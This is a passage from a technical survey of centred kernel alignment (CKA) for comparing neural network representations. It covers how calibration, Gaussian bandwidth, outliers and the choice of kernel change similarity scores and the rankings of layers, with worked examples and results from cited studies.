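After calibration, all 204 pairs of models were still more similar than chance at the 5% level, on both global and local measures. But calibration largely removed the increase in global similarity with capability. The researchers concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, and that there is little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

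In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that calibrating a maximum can itself remove a trend. The threshold for the maximum tends to lie near the largest chance level of any layer pair, but the pair with the highest real score may have a much lower chance level. For example, suppose a small model has a maximum score of 0.30 and a largest chance level of 0.10, and a large model has 0.36 and 0.25. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.22 (0.20/0.90) to 0.15 (0.11/0.75). Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because all its layer pairs have the same chance level.

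The test compared each of four families of language models with 17 vision models. The trend is measured by the rank correlation between the similarity score and language model size, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Parameters | Trend of maximum linear CKA, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
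| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the largest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score grew by 0.024 with each doubling of parameters and the threshold by only 0.0063, so the trend remained. Shi and colleagues had wrongly predicted that Pythia's trend would drop too, but their account of the threshold held up well. They used thresholds forecast from the features of individual models, along with the raw scores, to predict which of two calibrated scores would be higher. They could make a prediction in 352 of 357 Pythia comparisons, and all 352 were correct.

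They also calibrated linear CKA at a fixed position, either halfway through both models or at the last layer, and the trend kept its sign in all four families. This is the best evidence that the search over layers, rather than calibration alone, reversed the LLaMA-1 trend.

The mismatch between the best pair and the largest chance level does not fully explain the negative trend, however. When Shi and colleagues calibrated each LLaMA-1 layer pair against its own chance level and then took the maximum, the trend was still −0.88, although they had predicted that it would stay positive. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results also each come from only three model sizes, too few for any trend to reach statistical significance.

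Debiased CKA has a chance level of 0 for every layer pair, so calibration should hardly affect its trend. Calibration moved the trend by 0.06 or less in the four model families that Shi and colleagues studied, but in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* the trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01. The first study measures trends by model size within families, and the second by capability across families. This difference may account for part of the gap, but it does not explain why subtracting a threshold near 0 would remove a correlation of 0.65.

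Even the trend in neighbour overlap depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues' procedure clips extreme values and then scales each input's vector to length 1. After subtracting the chance level, the BLOOMZ trends halfway through the models were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with both steps. Without the clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that chance alone can make the maximum of ordinary CKA rise with width and depth, so the rise is not evidence of convergence. The trend disappears after calibration, but Shi and colleagues show that this can depend on the search over layers, so it is not evidence against convergence either. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall geometry of larger models converges. The rise in neighbour overlap is better supported because it survives calibration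 in both studies, although the BLOOMZ result shows that it can depend on clipping.

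## What the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel does

The RBF CKA score for the same two layers can change with the bandwidth σ. With a very large σ it equals linear CKA, and with a very small σ it is 1 for almost any two layers. RBF CKA can detect a nonlinear relation that linear CKA misses only at bandwidths between these extremes.

For example, suppose again that four inputs have activations (−3, −1, 1, 3) in a layer with one neuron. The table compares this layer with two others at several relative bandwidths c, where c is σ divided by the median distance between inputs in each layer.

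| Other layer | c near 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 4 | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, 1, 1) | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| The squares, (9, 1, 1, 9) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0 |

For the squares, which linear CKA does not detect, RBF CKA falls from 0.24 at c = 1 to 0.02 at c = 4. When c is close to 0, both comparisons give 0.58, although one pair of layers has a strong linear relation and the other has none.

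### Wide kernels and linear CKA

Alvarez (2022), in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proved that RBF CKA tends to linear CKA as the bandwidth grows. The proof starts from the series for the exponential. If d is the distance between inputs x and x′, the kernel is

exp(−d²/2σ²) = 1 − d²/2σ² + d⁴/8σ⁴ − …

The constant 1 is the same for every pair of inputs, so centring cancels it. The next term has three parts, because d² = ‖x‖² + ‖x′‖² − 2x · x′:

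−d²/2σ² = ( x · x′ − ‖x‖²/2 − ‖x′‖²/2 ) / σ²

Centring also removes the ‖x‖² term, which is constant along each row of the Gram matrix, and the ‖x′‖² term, which is constant down each column. This leaves the centred linear Gram matrix divided by σ². Dividing a Gram matrix by a constant does not change CKA, so the score approaches linear CKA.

The result fails without centring. In Alvarez's counterexample, two inputs have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one layer and (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the other. The uncentred linear score is 3/√14, or about 0.80, while the uncentred Gaussian score is 1 at every bandwidth. With centring, both scores are 1.

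The error comes from the later terms of the series, which matter most for the two inputs that are farthest apart. Alvarez therefore defines the eccentricity ρ as the largest distance between inputs divided by the median distance, taking the larger value of the two representations. The difference between RBF and linear CKA is then at most a constant times

(ρ/c)²

provided that c is at least ρ/2. At c = ρ, the kernel value for the farthest pair is 0.61, while the first two terms of the series give 0.50. At c = 2ρ, the two numbers are 0.882 and 0.875.

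### How quickly the two scores meet

Alvarez tested the result on 12 small public datasets, including DNA sequences, handwritten digits and chemical measurements of wines. All but one of the network designs had two fully connected hidden layers, with 16 to 1,024 neurons in the first and a quarter as many in the second. The other design had three hidden layers. Alvarez trained 50 networks for each dataset and design, then compared the first hidden layer with the last at 13 relative bandwidths from 1/16 to 256. The median eccentricity ranged from 1.9 to 25.

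The table gives the average difference between RBF and linear CKA, as a percentage of linear CKA, for four of these cases.

| Dataset and network | ρ | c = 1/16 | c = 1/4 | c = 1 | c = 4 | c = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe boards, three hidden layers | 4.2 | 706% | 141% | 44% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| DNA sequences, 128 neurons | 2.5 | 15% | 73% | 2.0% | 0.05% | < 0.01% |
| "Balloon", 1,024 neurons | 25 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 7.3% | 1.4% |
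| Wines, 128 neurons | 5.0 | 7.1% | 0.5% | 0.02% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |

At large bandwidths, the difference fell by a factor of about four with each doubling of c, as the theorem predicts. This pattern began at a larger c when the eccentricity was higher, with a correlation of 0.85. At bandwidths above ρ, the average difference never exceeded about 1.3%. Alvarez concludes that c should be below ρ if RBF CKA is meant to capture nonlinear structure.

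However, a bandwidth below ρ does not guarantee a noticeable difference between linear and RBF CKA. The wine networks had an eccentricity of 5, but their two scores were almost equal even at c = 1/4. In networks trained on a diabetes dataset, the two layers had nearly proportional linear Gram matrices. Linear CKA was therefore close to 1, and so was RBF CKA at most bandwidths, because proportional Gram matrices imply proportional distances. At c = 1, the difference was below 10% in all the networks with two hidden layers.

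A large difference does not necessarily indicate a nonlinear relation either. For the tic-tac-toe networks at c = 1/16, RBF CKA was about eight times linear CKA. A linear score of 0.12 and an RBF score close to 1 would produce this ratio, and a narrow enough kernel can give any two layers an RBF score close to 1.

Because ρ uses the largest distance, a few unusual inputs can determine it. The balloon dataset has 2,001 examples, and eight of them have lower values than the rest. In wider networks these eight moved farther from the others, and ρ rose from 15 to 25. As width increased, ρ fell or stayed about the same for most of the other datasets. Alvarez suggests replacing the maximum and the median with other quantiles to make the measure more robust.

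A follow-up paper, *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (Alvarez, 2026), explains the limit geometrically. A Gaussian kernel implicitly maps each input to a point in an infinite-dimensional space, and the kernel value is the dot product of two such points. Alvarez proved that as the bandwidth grows, the arrangement of these points approaches a scaled copy of the arrangement of the inputs. The paper tested this on 30 datasets with eccentricities (ρ) from 1.15 to 1,806. On all but the four most eccentric, the distances between points began to converge at the predicted rate when the bandwidth c was close to ρ. On those four, this had not happened by c = 128, the largest reliable bandwidth.

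The largest principal component also began to converge near ρ, but smaller components often needed wider kernels. Eccentricity explained 92% of the variation in the starting point for the largest component and 47% for the largest five together (both on a logarithmic scale). Since large components contribute most to CKA, the later convergence of smaller ones should have little effect on the score. With extremely wide kernels, all kernel values are so close to 1 that rounding errors become significant, but linear CKA gives the limit directly.

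### Narrow kernels and the identity matrix

The relative bandwidth determines how much an ordinary pair of inputs can contribute to the score. The table gives the kernel value for two inputs separated by half the median distance, the median distance and twice the median distance.

| c | Half the median | Median | Twice the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.000004 | about 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.000004 |
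| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

As c falls towards 0, the kernel value of every pair of different inputs falls towards 0, while the kernel value of an input with itself remains 1. The Gram matrix therefore approaches the identity matrix I, and its centred form approaches the centring matrix H. This happens in both layers, whatever they have learned, so

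CKA(I, I) = tr(H) / √( tr(H) · tr(H) ) = 1

The result holds only if all inputs have distinct activations in each layer. The four-input example has a limit of 0.58 because each comparison layer maps two different inputs to the same activation. If those activations differed even slightly, the limit would be 1.

This limit is also the chance level, because shuffling the rows and columns of an identity matrix in the same way leaves it unchanged. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, RBF CKA with a small bandwidth showed no similarity between vision and language models after calibration. The researchers inferred that the models match in which inputs are neighbours but not in the distances between them.

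How much CKA with a Gaussian kernel reveals about local distances depends on the bandwidth. If the kernel is so narrow that both Gram matrices are close to the identity, any remaining information comes mostly from the few closest pairs of inputs. The distances between ordinary neighbours could still be similar in both models, but CKA would barely reflect this because the kernel values for those pairs would be almost 0.

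Kernel CCA, a nonlinear form of canonical correlation analysis, has a similar problem. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) cites Francis Bach and Michael Jordan's finding that the first correlation rises as the Gaussian kernel narrows. The paper recommends comparing any reported correlation with the value that unrelated data give at the same settings. The same advice applies to RBF CKA.

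Debiased CKA avoids the false score of 1 because it sets the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero. *MIRCID* (2026), a study of models of how drugs work, uses debiased CKA with a Gaussian kernel. It sets the bandwidth to the median distance in the training data (c = 1) and computes the score on separate test data.

Removing the diagonal leaves very little to measure when c is small. Suppose only 10 pairs among 1,000 inputs are close enough in each layer to have a kernel value near 1, and all other pairs have values near 0. Debiased CKA is then approximately the fraction of close pairs that the two layers share. If they share three, the score is about 0.3, and one more shared pair raises it to about 0.4, even though there are 499,500 pairs. If no pairs are close, the formula divides zero by zero. Nguyen and colleagues computed RBF CKA with batches of 1,000 images instead of their usual 256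 to reduce the variance at small c.

### High dimensions leave little room between the limits

A useful bandwidth gives noticeably different kernel values to near and distant inputs. This becomes difficult when nearly all inputs are the same distance apart, as happens with many independent dimensions. Each dimension adds its own random amount to the squared distance, and the relative variation of the sum shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. For Gaussian activations, the standard deviation of the squared distance, divided by its mean, is

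√(2/PR)

where PR is the participation ratio. The result is 35% for a participation ratio of 16 and 4.5% for 1,000. Among 1,000 inputs with 16 equally variable dimensions, distances range from roughly 0.3 to 1.9 times the median. With 1,000 such dimensions, they range only from about 0.9 to 1.1 times the median.

In the 1,000-dimensional case, the kernel values at c = 1 lie between about 0.54 and 0.67. The exponential is almost a straight line over this range, so the off-diagonal entries are nearly a linear function of the squared distances. After centring, they match the off-diagonal entries of a linear Gram matrix, up to a constant factor. At c = 0.4, this is still roughly true for most pairs. At c = 0.2, even the closest pair has a kernel value of about 0.00004, so the Gram matrix is almost the identity.

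In this case, narrowing the kernel therefore moves ordinary RBF CKA from near the linear score towards 1, with almost no range of bandwidths in which it can detect nonlinear structure. Most of the change comes from the diagonal of the kernel matrix, which becomes larger relative to the other entries. Debiased RBF CKA, which omits the diagonal, stays close to debiased linear CKA until the kernel is very narrow.

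Alvarez also notes that ρ is close to 1 when distances concentrate, so a kernel much wider than the median distance behaves linearly. This may be one reason Kornblith and colleagues found similar results with linear and Gaussian kernels in most experiments. However, even a layer with thousands of neurons can have a low participation ratio, and its distances then vary enough for the bandwidth to matter.

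The same c can also give quite different kernel values in two layers. At c = 0.4, the closest pair in the 16-dimensional case has a kernel value of about 0.75, compared with 0.08 in the 1,000-dimensional case. The same relative bandwidth makes the kernel values equal at the median distance, but not at shorter distances.

### The two-cube test

Concentrated distances explain a puzzling result from Davari and colleagues. They drew 10,000 random points from each of two unit cubes in 1,000 dimensions. The cubes' centres were 1.1 apart along the first axis, so a flat boundary could separate them. They then moved one cube up to 50 units in a random direction and computed CKA between the points before and after the move.

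Linear CKA fell below 0.2, and so did RBF CKA at c = 1 and c = 0.5. At c = 0.2, the RBF CKA score did not change. Davari and colleagues suggest that such a narrow kernel captures only very local and possibly trivial relationships, though the stable score could look like an advantage because the arrangement of points within each cube had not changed.

The distances support their interpretation. Two random points in the same cube are typically 12.9 apart, with a standard deviation of about 2% of that distance. With c = 0.2, σ is about 2.6 and the kernel value of a typical pair is 0.000004. Even the closest of the roughly 200 million pairs has a value below 0.0001, so the Gram matrix of the original points is almost exactly the identity.

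Moving one cube leaves the distances within each cube unchanged. It generally increases the distances between points in different cubes, but the kernel values for those pairs were already negligible. As long as σ remains near 2.6, the second Gram matrix is also almost the identity, and CKA stays at 1. Two unrelated sets of 20,000 random points from such cubes would also have a CKA of 1. The flat curve at c = 0.2 therefore does not show that the narrow kernel detects the preserved structure.

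Davari and colleagues found it surprising that the other scores dropped after such short moves. The formula for linear CKA explains this. Moving half the points by t adds a variance of t²/4 along one direction, while each original dimension has a variance of 1/12 within a cube. A move of about 11, which is shorter than the typical distance between two points in the same cube, lowers linear CKA to 0.2. As the move grows, the score approaches about 0.11.

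The kernel at c = 1 is nearly linear on the original points, so its score has almost the same limit as linear CKA if σ stays on the scale of the distances within a cube. For the moved points, kernel values between the cubes fall to 0 while those within each cube stay near 0.6, so the Gram matrix mainly reflects which cube each point belongs to. The Gaussian kernel therefore does little to reduce the effect of a large group of inputs moving together.

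### Outliers under the Gaussian kernel

A single outlier has much less influence with a Gaussian kernel than with a linear one. As the outlier moves away, its Gaussian kernel value with every other input falls toward 0, and moving it farther then changes almost nothing. With 10,000 inputs, an outlier affects only about 0.02% of the entries in the Gram matrix, and each can change by at most 1. In a linear Gram matrix, the outlier's entries can grow without limit.

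A Gaussian kernel gives less protection against an extreme token as its bandwidth grows. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, the first token is extremely far from the rest, and the other 99 are all at the median distance from one another. When the bandwidth equals the median distance (c = 1), the component that separates the first token from the rest accounts for 14% of the sum of squared entries in the centred Gram matrix. This share rises to 72% at c = 2 and 99.9% at c = 10. A researcher who uses a Gaussian kernel to limit the effect of one extreme token therefore needs a bandwidth of about the median distance or less.

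Outliers also raise ρ, which widens the range of bandwidths at which RBF and linear CKA can differ. If the first token is 700 median distances away, the theorem guarantees that the two scores are close only when c is well above 700. At c = 10, the kernel is nearly linear for the ordinary tokens but not for the first one.

In some ResNets, small groups of images, called dominant datapoints, have very large activations. Nguyen and colleagues examined Gram matrices from layers inside the block structure and found that dominant images had activations in similar directions but of different sizes, so they were usually far from one another as well as from ordinary images. The Gaussian kernel therefore gave each dominant image a low similarity to nearly every other image, whereas with the linear kernel, the very large similarities between dominant images outweighed everything else in the matrix.

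### Cosine, Laplace and polynomial kernels

Other standard kernels weight extreme inputs differently. Suppose two dominant inputs have activation vectors of length 100 and 150 in the same direction, while ordinary inputs have vectors of length 1 that are perpendicular to one another and to the dominant ones. The table lists the kernel values. For kernels that need a bandwidth, σ is the distance between two ordinary inputs.

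| Kernel | Formula | Two dominant inputs | One dominant, one ordinary | Two ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x · x′ | 15,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | (x · x′ + 1)² | 225 million | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine | x · x′ / (‖x‖ ‖x′‖) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian | exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²) | about 0 | about 0 | 0.61 |
| Laplace | exp(−‖x − x′‖ / σ) | about 0 | about 0 | 0.37 |

The cosine kernel gives the same result as dividing each input's activation vector by its length and then using the linear kernel. This prevents very long vectors from dominating, but the kernel still distinguishes dominant images from ordinary ones. Nguyen and colleagues found high cosine similarity within each group and low similarity between them. Unlike linear and RBF CKA, cosine CKA can change when the same vector is added to every input's activations, because this changes the angles between them.

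A polynomial kernel can detect nonlinear relations because it includes products of activations, but it makes extreme inputs more influential. If an input is 10 times as long as the others, its diagonal entry is about 100 times as large with a linear kernel and up to 10,000 times as large with a polynomial kernel of degree 2. The polynomial kernel also depends on the position of the origin and on the overall scale of the activations, the latter because of the added constant.

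The Laplace kernel uses the distance instead of its square. Its values decay more gradually at long distances, so the kernel matrix approaches the identity matrix more slowly as the bandwidth narrows. At c = 0.2, the Laplace kernel's value at the median distance is 0.007, compared with 0.000004 for the Gaussian kernel.

The two kernels also have different limits at large bandwidths. The Laplace series begins with 1 − d/σ, and an unsquared distance does not reduce to a dot product after centring. Laplace CKA therefore tends to the square of distance correlation, a measure of statistical dependence that can detect nonlinear relations. For the activations (−3, −1, 1, 3) and their squares, Laplace CKA tends to 0.28 and RBF CKA to 0. A very wide Laplace kernel can therefore detect a relation that a very wide Gaussian kernel misses, but very distant inputs also regain much of their influence because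 −d has no lower bound.

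## How the ranking of layers and architectures changes with the kernel

Linear and RBF CKA give the same matching layers in small convolutional networks, but they can rank layers differently in Transformers, large residual networks and deep networks that sort images into many classes.

### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues proposed the layer-matching test as a sanity check. It compares networks that share an architecture and differ only in their random starting weights. Each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer in the same position in another. The researchers trained ten small convolutional networks of ten layers each on CIFAR-10 and left out the output layers. Matching the remaining nine layers of each network against the nine other networks gives 810 matches, and guessing would get about 11% of them right.

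| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, c = 0.2 | 80.6% |
| RBF CKA, c = 0.4 | 99.1% |
| RBF CKA, c = 0.8 | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |

The gap between 99.3% and 99.1% is a single match out of 810. Normalisation matters far more than the kernel here. Linear HSIC, which is linear CKA without the division by the norms of the Gram matrices, is 77 percentage points less accurate, probably because layers with large activations score highest in most comparisons.

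Only the narrowest Gaussian kernel did clearly worse than linear CKA, with 157 wrong matches. As the kernel narrows, every Gram matrix approaches the identity and every score approaches 1, so the gap between the correct layer's score and its neighbours' scores shrinks. This is a likely reason for the errors, though Kornblith and colleagues did not test it.

In these results, the linear kernel did as well as the best Gaussian one and had no bandwidth to set badly. This is only limited evidence that the choice of kernel is unimportant, because the test records only which layer has the highest score. Two kernels can both pass it and still disagree about all the other layers. The test is also fairly easy, since the ten-layer network changes its image resolution and number of channels twice, which helps to distinguish its layers. And because the networks have equal depth, every layer has a known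 counterpart, which isn't true when comparing a 12-layer network with a 48-layer one.

### The same test on Transformers

In an appendix, Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, so guessing would get about 8% right. The sublayers alternate between attention and feed-forward processing. The researchers fed in 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences and recorded the activations at four points in each sublayer: after layer normalisation, after a step that multiplies each neuron by its own learned factor, after the attention or feed-forward operation, and after the residual addition.

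| Measure | Normalisation | Scaling | Attention or feed-forward | Residual addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 78.6% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| RBF CKA, c = 0.2 | 76.5% | 73.1% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| RBF CKA, c = 0.4 | 92.3% | 96.5% | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| RBF CKA, c = 0.8 | 80.8% | 95.8% | 93.6% | 90.0% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 87.8% | 87.8% | 95.3% | 95.2% |

Kornblith and colleagues wrote that RBF CKA and CCA did "slightly better" than the other measures. That understates the difference after the residual addition, where linear CKA made about 285 errors in 1,080 matches and RBF CKA at c = 0.4 made about 20. The point after the residual addition is also a natural place to record a Transformer's activations, because the next sublayer receives exactly these activations.

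The first two columns give a clue to the cause. After layer normalisation, every token's activation vector has the same length, so no token can dominate the linear kernel by being longer. Linear CKA still trailed RBF CKA at c = 0.4 by about 14 points. The scaling step then raised linear CKA from 78.6% to 95.6%, although it only reweights the neurons and adds no information about the tokens. CCA is unaffected by such reweighting and stayed at 87.8%. Many of linear CKA's errors after normalisation must therefore come from the relative weight of the neurons. RBF CKA at c = 0.4 gained only four points from the scaling step, so it depended much less on that weighting.

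After the residual addition, tokens can again differ in length, and the activations also contain whatever earlier sublayers added. Either could hurt the linear kernel, but the study did not separate their effects. The Gaussian kernel's advantage also depends on its bandwidth. With c = 0.2, it gave 76.2% after the residual addition, barely above linear CKA.

### Heatmaps of small and large ResNets

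Nguyen and colleagues compared whole heatmaps instead of best matches. They used three ResNets: a 38-layer network at standard width, a 38-layer network at ten times that width, and a 164-layer network at standard width. For each network, they drew heatmaps with the linear kernel, the cosine kernel and Gaussian kernels at c = 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10. For the Gaussian kernels, they computed the median distance separately in each layer.

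The eight heatmaps looked similar for the small network but differed markedly for the wide and the deep network, where the linear kernel gave particularly strong blocks of near-identical layers. A researcher using the linear kernel could therefore conclude that a long run of layers is interchangeable, while another kernel would show differences between those layers.

Nguyen and colleagues then removed the dominant datapoints, the small group of images with very large activations. They identified these images by their position on the first principal component of one layer, layer 76 in the wide network and layer 276 in the deep one. The large blocks disappeared under every kernel, as did most of the differences between kernels, so the heatmaps for different kernels were about as similar to each other as they were for the small network. This is good evidence that the differences between kernels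 came mainly from a few images, although the heatmaps were compared by eye and not with a numerical measure of agreement.

The linear kernel multiplies the large activation lengths of these images, the cosine kernel ignores length, and the Gaussian kernel treats each dominant image as far from every other image. A simplified calculation shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose two layers have the same dominant images but arrange the ordinary images in unrelated ways. The activations of the dominant images all point in one direction, and their lengths are at least 100, far apart from one another, and the same in both layers. The activations of the ordinary images have length 1 and spread evenly over 16 other directions. The table gives the CKA between the two layers with unlimited inputs, for two shares of dominant images that Nguyen and colleagues observed in batches of 128. The Gaussian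 bandwidth is a multiple of the typical distance between ordinary images.

| Kernel | 2 in 128 dominant (as in the deep network) | 14 in 128 dominant (as in the wide network) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian, twice the typical distance | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Gaussian, the typical distance | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Gaussian, half the typical distance | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Cosine | 0.004 | 0.16 |

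Every score in the table would be 0 without the dominant images. The linear score is 1 however few of them there are, because their long activation vectors make up for their small number, while the scores under the other kernels depend on how many there are. A Gaussian kernel with its bandwidth set to the typical distance nearly removes the effect of two dominant images in 128, but 14 still produce a score of 0.43 between layers that otherwise have nothing in common. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that every kernel they tried was sensitive to dominant images, in different ways and to different degrees.

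The calculation also shows why the order of layers can change. Inside a block, linear CKA gives nearly every pair of layers the same score, so the best match depends on tiny differences. A narrower kernel gives the ordinary images more weight, which may change the best match.

### Where the representation changes in ResNet-152

Different kernels can give different results about depth even when no images dominate. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) studied where in a 152-layer ResNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, the images take up the arrangement they have in the output layer. They compared the output layer with earlier layers using CKA with a linear kernel and with a very narrow Gaussian kernel, on 5,000 images, 100 from each of 50 classes.

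Linear CKA between each layer and the output rose steadily, starting in the early layers, so by this measure the network approaches its final representation gradually. With a narrow Gaussian kernel, the rise came near the end of the network and became sharper as the bandwidth shrank.

The late change also appears in a measure that uses no kernel. On 90,000 images from 300 classes, Doimo and colleagues counted how many of an image's 30 nearest neighbours in each layer were also among its 30 nearest neighbours in the output. The overlap stayed close to 0 up to layer 142, then reached 0.35 at layer 151 and 0.73 at layer 152. The share of neighbours from the image's own class rose from 0.10 to 0.72 over the same layers. This share also rose sharply in the late layers of five other networks of different depths from the ResNet and VGG families.

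The bandwidths in this study are not comparable with the values of c used elsewhere. Doimo and colleagues set σ to between 0.1 and 2 times the average distance from an image to its nearest neighbour, whereas c is a multiple of the median distance between all images. They do not give the ratio of the two distances, so an exact conversion is impossible. Nearest neighbours are normally closer than the median distance, so the 0.2 in their main comparison corresponds to a c below 0.2. The ratio also varies with depth. Near the output, images of the same class cluster together, so nearest neighbours are much closer than the median distance, and the same multiplier corresponds to a smaller c than in the middle of the network.

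With a bandwidth of 0.2 times the nearest-neighbour distance, the Gaussian kernel value for an average pair of nearest neighbours is 0.000004. Ordinary RBF CKA would then be close to 1 in almost every layer, but the published curve resembles the neighbour overlap, which is near 0 for most of the network. This suggests that the calculation left out the comparison of each image with itself, as debiased CKA does. Even so, the score would depend on unusually close pairs. The neighbour overlap is therefore stronger evidence for a late change than the Gaussian curve, which supports it.

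The steady rise of linear CKA can be correct too. By layer 97, the images had split into two large groups, mostly animals in one and mostly artefacts in the other. These groups persisted until layer 142 and then split into many small groups, each for a single class, although the division between animals and artefacts was still visible in the output layer. A measure that gives most weight to large distances can register this division long before images of the same class become neighbours. Doimo and colleagues similarly argue that linear CKA picks up broad concepts that the middle layers already separate.

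Scale affects the neighbour measure in the same way. The late transition was clear with 30 neighbours but not with 300, the number of images in each class.

They give the choice of dataset as another reason why earlier studies found smoother changes. When they trained the same architecture on simpler data, the share of same-class neighbours rose less abruptly. For handwritten digits, the share was already 0.78 in the raw images. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so its coarse and fine divisions differ less than those of ImageNet. The agreement between kernels in the layer-matching test may therefore be partly due to CIFAR-10, as well as to the small networks.

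### Recent studies with both kernels

Ergün, Chandarana and colleagues (2026), in *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI*, found the same broad pattern with both kernels. They trained four 12-layer Transformers on unlabelled brain scans. One reconstructs missing parts of a scan, another predicts the internal representation of those parts, and the other two are variants of these with an extra training goal. The researchers then fine-tuned all four to tell healthy people from patients with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment.

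Ergün and colleagues compared each basic network with its variant, layer by layer, using debiased CKA with the linear kernel and with a Gaussian kernel at c = 0.4. They excluded the first layer because its scores were unstable. Before fine-tuning, the two networks in each pair were similar at every depth. After fine-tuning, similarity dropped in the middle layers and partly or fully recovered in later layers. They describe this pattern for both kernels and both diagnoses, so the kernel did not change which part of the network differed most. They describe the shape of the curves but not whether neighbouring layers changed places in the ranking.

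Agreement between kernels in the last layers is less informative than it looks. After fine-tuning for Alzheimer's disease, the networks' final embeddings formed two compact groups. The silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are tight and far apart, rose from about 0.01 to between 0.79 and 0.92. If a layer reduces its inputs to two tight clusters, a linear kernel and a sufficiently wide Gaussian kernel must agree, because both produce a centred Gram matrix that reflects only cluster membership.

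With two clusters, the median rule can also change what the Gaussian kernel measures. If 300 scans are split equally between two diagnoses, 49.8% of the pairs share a diagnosis, so the median distance is between scans in different clusters. With a 60:40 split, 52% of the pairs share a diagnosis, and the median distance is between scans in the same cluster. At c = 0.4, the kernel then mostly compares scans from people with the same diagnosis.

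*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compares vision and language models across architectures. Their similarity rose with capability almost equally under linear and RBF CKA, and the choice of kernel mattered much less than the correction for chance. Many pairs of models could still swap ranks between the two kernels, even with such similar overall trends.

*CAST* found a sharper contrast in a different quantity. For each layer of a language model, it estimates the linear map from the layer's input to its output and counts the map's large singular values, a measure of how many dimensions the layer uses. In GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the count fell from 740 in the second layer to 323 in the fourth and returned to 756 in the last. When *CAST* first passed the activations through features that approximate a Gaussian kernel at c = 1, the count stayed high throughout, so the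 middle layers no longer stood out as the most compressed. Part of this contrast may come from the kernel itself, because a Gaussian kernel spreads even simple data over many dimensions. *CAST* computed CKA only with the Gaussian kernel, so its results don't show how CKA scores differ between kernels.

CKA with a Gaussian (RBF) kernel is still largely a global measure when the bandwidth is set to the median distance. In *Time Series, Vision, and Language*, Yashwante and Yu (2026) used this measure on 34 combinations of image, text and time-series models, after training small additional networks to bring their representations together. In one combination, RBF CKA averaged 0.66, but only about 10% of an input's five nearest neighbours were shared between models. Yashwante and Yu call this local agreement weak, though with 2,000 inputs chance would give only 0.25%. Their results show that a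 high RBF CKA score at this bandwidth is not evidence that most neighbours match. They did not compute linear CKA, so the study cannot show whether the kernel changes the ranking.

### When the kernels agree and when they part

The linear and RBF kernels tend to agree when no small group of inputs dominates the activations and when the coarse and fine arrangements of the inputs change at similar depths. Small networks trained on CIFAR-10 appear to meet both conditions. The kernels also agree when the bandwidth is large, because RBF CKA then approaches linear CKA, so a robustness check at c = 5 or 10 adds little unless a few inputs are extremely far from the rest.

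Changing the kernel can reverse the ranking of two candidates when one matches the reference better at large distances and the other at small distances. Suppose a reference layer has one neuron and places eight inputs in four close pairs, at −3.1 and −2.9; −1.1 and −0.9; 0.9 and 1.1; and 2.9 and 3.1. Layer A keeps the order of the inputs but spaces them evenly from −3.5 to 3.5, so the close pairs disappear. Layer B keeps each pair together but moves the pairs, which now sit, in the same order, at 0.9 and 1.1; −3.1 and −2.9; 2.9 and 3.1; and −1.1 and −0.9.

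| Compared with the reference | Linear CKA | RBF CKA, c = 0.2 | Chance level for RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A (same order, pairs broken) | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Layer B (same pairs, order changed) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

Linear CKA ranks layer A first, and the narrow Gaussian kernel ranks layer B first. Both rankings are valid, but they answer different questions. Layer A is the better match in terms of whether two networks share a large-scale arrangement, and layer B in terms of whether they treat the same inputs as near-duplicates. The raw Gaussian scores need to be read alongside the chance levels, since 0.82 looks high but is only moderately above what re-paired inputs would give.

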